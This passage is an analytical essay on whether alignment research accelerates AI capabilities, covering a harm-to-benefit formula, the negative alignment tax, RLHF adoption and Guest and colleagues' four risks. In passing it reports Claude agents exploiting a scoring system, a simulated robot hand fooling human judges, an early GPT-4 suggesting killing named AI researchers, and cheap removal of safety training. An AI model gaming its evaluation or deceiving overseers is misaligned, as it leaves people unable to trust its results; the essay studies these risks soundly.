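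If we lose a year and get the same half-year back later, we end up a quarter of a year worse off if a later year is worth 1.5 times as much (1 − 0.5 × 1.5), and half a year better off if it is worth three times as much. This comment's writer thought faster progress had probably been harmful since about the time of GPT-3, though less harmful than it appears.

### Estimating the capability externality

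Another reply to Conjecture uses three factors to compare the harm from the speedup with the safety benefit. A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety. B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities, relative to how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. C is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, relative to the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month.

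harm from acceleration / safety benefit = A × B × C

In one month, the safety researchers produce a month of safety progress and A × B months of capability progress. Multiplying by C converts the capability progress into months of safety progress lost. If A × B × C is above 100 percent, the work does more harm than good.

The guesses in the reply are 1 to 10 percent for A, 10 percent for B and 10 for C. According to the reply, many people in AI safety would put B at around 100 percent or, for the best alignment research, even at ten times the effect of ordinary capability work. The first and last rows of the table also use different values for C, 5 and 20, to show how much the result can vary.

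| Inputs | A | B | C | Harm as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1% | 10% | 5 | 0.5% |
| The reply, low A | 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| The reply, high A | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| High A with a higher B | 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| Pessimistic | 10% | 1,000% | 20 | 2,000% |

The estimated harm ranges from negligible to 20 times the benefit, so the formula can't settle the dispute. But it shows that B matters most, because guesses about it differ a hundredfold. To get evidence about B, researchers could trace which advances in commercial models began as safety research and estimate how soon others would have made them.

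The reply also lowers its estimate of 1 to 10 percent, because capability research accounts for perhaps less than 30 percent of what brings powerful AI closer. More computing power, experience with products and newly trained people also contribute. Multiplying the estimate by 0.3 gives 0.3 to 3 percent.

An equally important correction goes in the other direction, because the formula assumes that a month of safety research produces a month of useful safety progress. If only a quarter of the research works, the benefit is a quarter as large, and 10 percent becomes 40 percent. According to the reply, many arguments about acceleration may really be about whether the research works, since research that doesn't help isn't worth doing even if it causes no acceleration.

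Refusing to do work with side effects also does harm. The reply includes a guess that avoiding 30 percent of possible safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30 percent, because the remaining topics would become crowded.

These are averages for the whole field, and a single project can be far from average. For RLHF, we can replace A × B with the estimates from the dispute over ChatGPT. If C is 10, a speedup of three days is worthwhile only if RLHF brought safety research forward by more than 30 days. For a speedup of 4 to 8 weeks, the threshold is 40 to 80 weeks. Someone could reasonably believe that RLHF gave safety researchers an extra month, but the claim that it gave them an extra year or more needs a much stronger argument.

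### Safer methods that developers adopt for profit

Methods with a negative alignment tax also make a system more capable, so by the reasoning above they pose the greatest risk of speeding up the field. Some researchers look for them anyway. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that companies will build more capable AI whatever safety researchers do, so the best safety method is one that competition forces them to adopt. It points out that the leading companies all adopted RLHF, probably because it improved their products.

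The post also reports a survey of over 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70 percent disagreed with the strictest position, that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. Respondents overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capability work. These results have no bearing on whether the strictest position is right.

Adoption can matter more than a method's effect in a single system. Suppose method X halves the harm from any system that uses it but makes the system worse at its job, so only a fifth of the market adopts it. Total harm falls by 10 percent. Method Y reduces harm per use by only 20 percent but improves the product, and nine-tenths of the market adopts it. If use doesn't change, total harm falls by 18 percent. But the better product will probably attract more use. If use of systems with method Y grows by 10 percent, total harm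 falls by only 11 percent (0.9 × 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.1 = 0.89). Growth of 25 percent cancels the reduction, and growth of 30 percent raises total harm by 4 percent.

One commenter argued that RLHF only seems to have a negative tax because people train for helpfulness and harmlessness together. A company that rewarded helpfulness alone would probably get a more capable model, so training for harmlessness still has a tax. Another commenter pointed out that the method still has a tax if a company could gain more capability by spending the same money elsewhere.

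The most serious objection is that a method can improve today's products without making safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. A negative alignment tax, meaning that alignment makes a model more capable, may disappear in the systems that matter most. The tax can also change sign with scale. The post quotes a 2022 Anthropic study in which alignment training improved large models but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable.

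*The case for a negative alignment tax* accepts much of this. It calls its own examples weak, warns against safetywashing, and doesn't recommend pressing ahead with capabilities until strong methods of this kind exist. There are good reasons to look for such methods, but anyone who claims to have found one needs separate evidence that harm fell, that companies adopted the safety part along with the rest, and that use stayed below the break-even point.

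### Capabilities that alignment research could use

Some researchers want to speed up particular capabilities so that AI systems can do more alignment research. They often choose conceptual or philosophical reasoning, where there are no known correct answers to check against. If AI became good at this reasoning before it became dangerous in other ways, it could help solve alignment in time.

One objection to this plan, published on LessWrong in 2026, is that the same weaknesses, including poor judgment in tasks without clear answers, hold back both alignment research and ordinary AI research. A method that fixes those weaknesses would therefore probably speed up both. Asking a model to think step by step helped lead to today's reasoning models, though it once looked like a harmless way to get better answers. A general speedup would also leave less time for work that AI can't easily accelerate,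 such as negotiating a pause or building ways to verify one.

Another part of the argument is that ability may not be the main obstacle to handing alignment research to AI systems. People can hand over this work only if they trust the system, and one that flatters or deceives them would do more harm if it were a more skillful researcher. Ordinary commercial work will probably produce the ability anyway. Working directly on making AI systems trustworthy would help with the same plan, with less risk of speeding up the rest of AI development.

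Defenders can reply that companies already spend so much on capabilities that a small safety project won't change the pace. But it is hard to claim at the same time that a valuable capability is easy to improve, that it overlaps with what companies want, and that companies have already found all the easy improvements. Improving a capability for safety works best when the capability is useful for alignment and nearly useless for other research, and nobody has clearly demonstrated such a capability.

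Recent experience gives the critics some support. The Claude agents that did so well at weak-to-strong generalization also exploited the scoring system, so people still had to work out which results to believe. The 2026 argument is only that the plan is an unnecessary gamble, not that it is sure to do harm.

### Other ways alignment progress can do harm

Guest and colleagues list four ways that alignment work can increase the risk of a large-scale disaster. Besides the dangerous valley, one is that alignment work may advance capabilities more than safeguards. They describe several ways this could happen. A more useful system brings in money for the next one and helps engineers build it. Research into how models work can inspire better designs. Warnings about powerful AI can also make people want to build it, and they note that concern about AI risk contributed to the founding of Anthropic,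 DeepMind and OpenAI.

They recommend that governments and charities prefer work with a high ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness, because companies already have reasons to pay for the rest. But the ratio can mislead if applied mechanically. A project that produces 1 unit of safety progress and no capability progress has a better ratio than one that produces 10 units of safety progress and 1 of capability progress. But if a unit of capability progress does as much harm as 3 units of safety progress do good, the second project is far better (10 − 3 = 7, compared with 1).

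Alignment work can also create a false sense of security. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand fooled the people judging it by placing itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A method may also work well now and fail on later systems, after its success has persuaded governments that they don't need new rules. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't train its chatbot Sydney better. Sydney did little damage and made many people aware of the problem.

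The last danger is that the principal, the person or organization whose wishes the system follows, is malicious. A more obedient system helps a government that wants to watch its citizens or a developer that wants to seize power. Such principals would hesitate to use a system that might fail or act against them. Better alignment removes that deterrent, so harm can become more severe even as accidents become rarer.

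The effect of training on harmful use depends on whose wishes the system learns to follow. Aligning a model better with a responsible developer makes it refuse more of its users' harmful requests, while making it more helpful to everyone can make it refuse fewer. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, an early version of GPT-4 trained only to be helpful suggested killing leading AI researchers, whom it named. OpenAI trained the model further before release, but anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can cheaply undo such safety training. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 study that largely removed a model's safety training for hundreds of dollars.

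They still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if funders and governments guard against the four problems.

### The questions that decide a case

*Would others have done it soon?* If another group would have published the same method six months later, the project brings both its capability gain and its safety benefit forward by only six months. Researchers who use this argument to dismiss the harm have to apply it to the benefit as well, which was part of Habryka's complaint about RLHF. The project looks better if the other group would have released the capability without the safeguard, and worse if the safeguard would have arrived anyway but the capability would not have.

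A method's effect on total risk depends partly on who adopts it. It may do little to reduce that risk if careful developers use it and reckless ones ignore it, but if everyone uses it, it also reaches malicious principals. It also matters whether adopters can take the profitable part without the safety part, and whether they will use the improvement to enter riskier markets or shorten their tests. A developer can answer some of these questions by stating in advance how much growth in use would cancel the safety gain, then publishing the actual growth.

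*Does the safety benefit last as systems improve?* A speedup makes every later system arrive sooner, but a safeguard may work for only one generation. Suppose a method prevents 100 serious incidents a year but also makes the next generation of systems arrive in 21 months instead of 24. The new generation causes 1,000 more incidents a year than the old one. If the method stops working when the new systems arrive, it will have prevented 175 incidents, and the early arrival will have caused 250. If it still prevents 100 incidents a year in the new generation, it will offset the remaining 75 in nine months and produce a net reduction after that.
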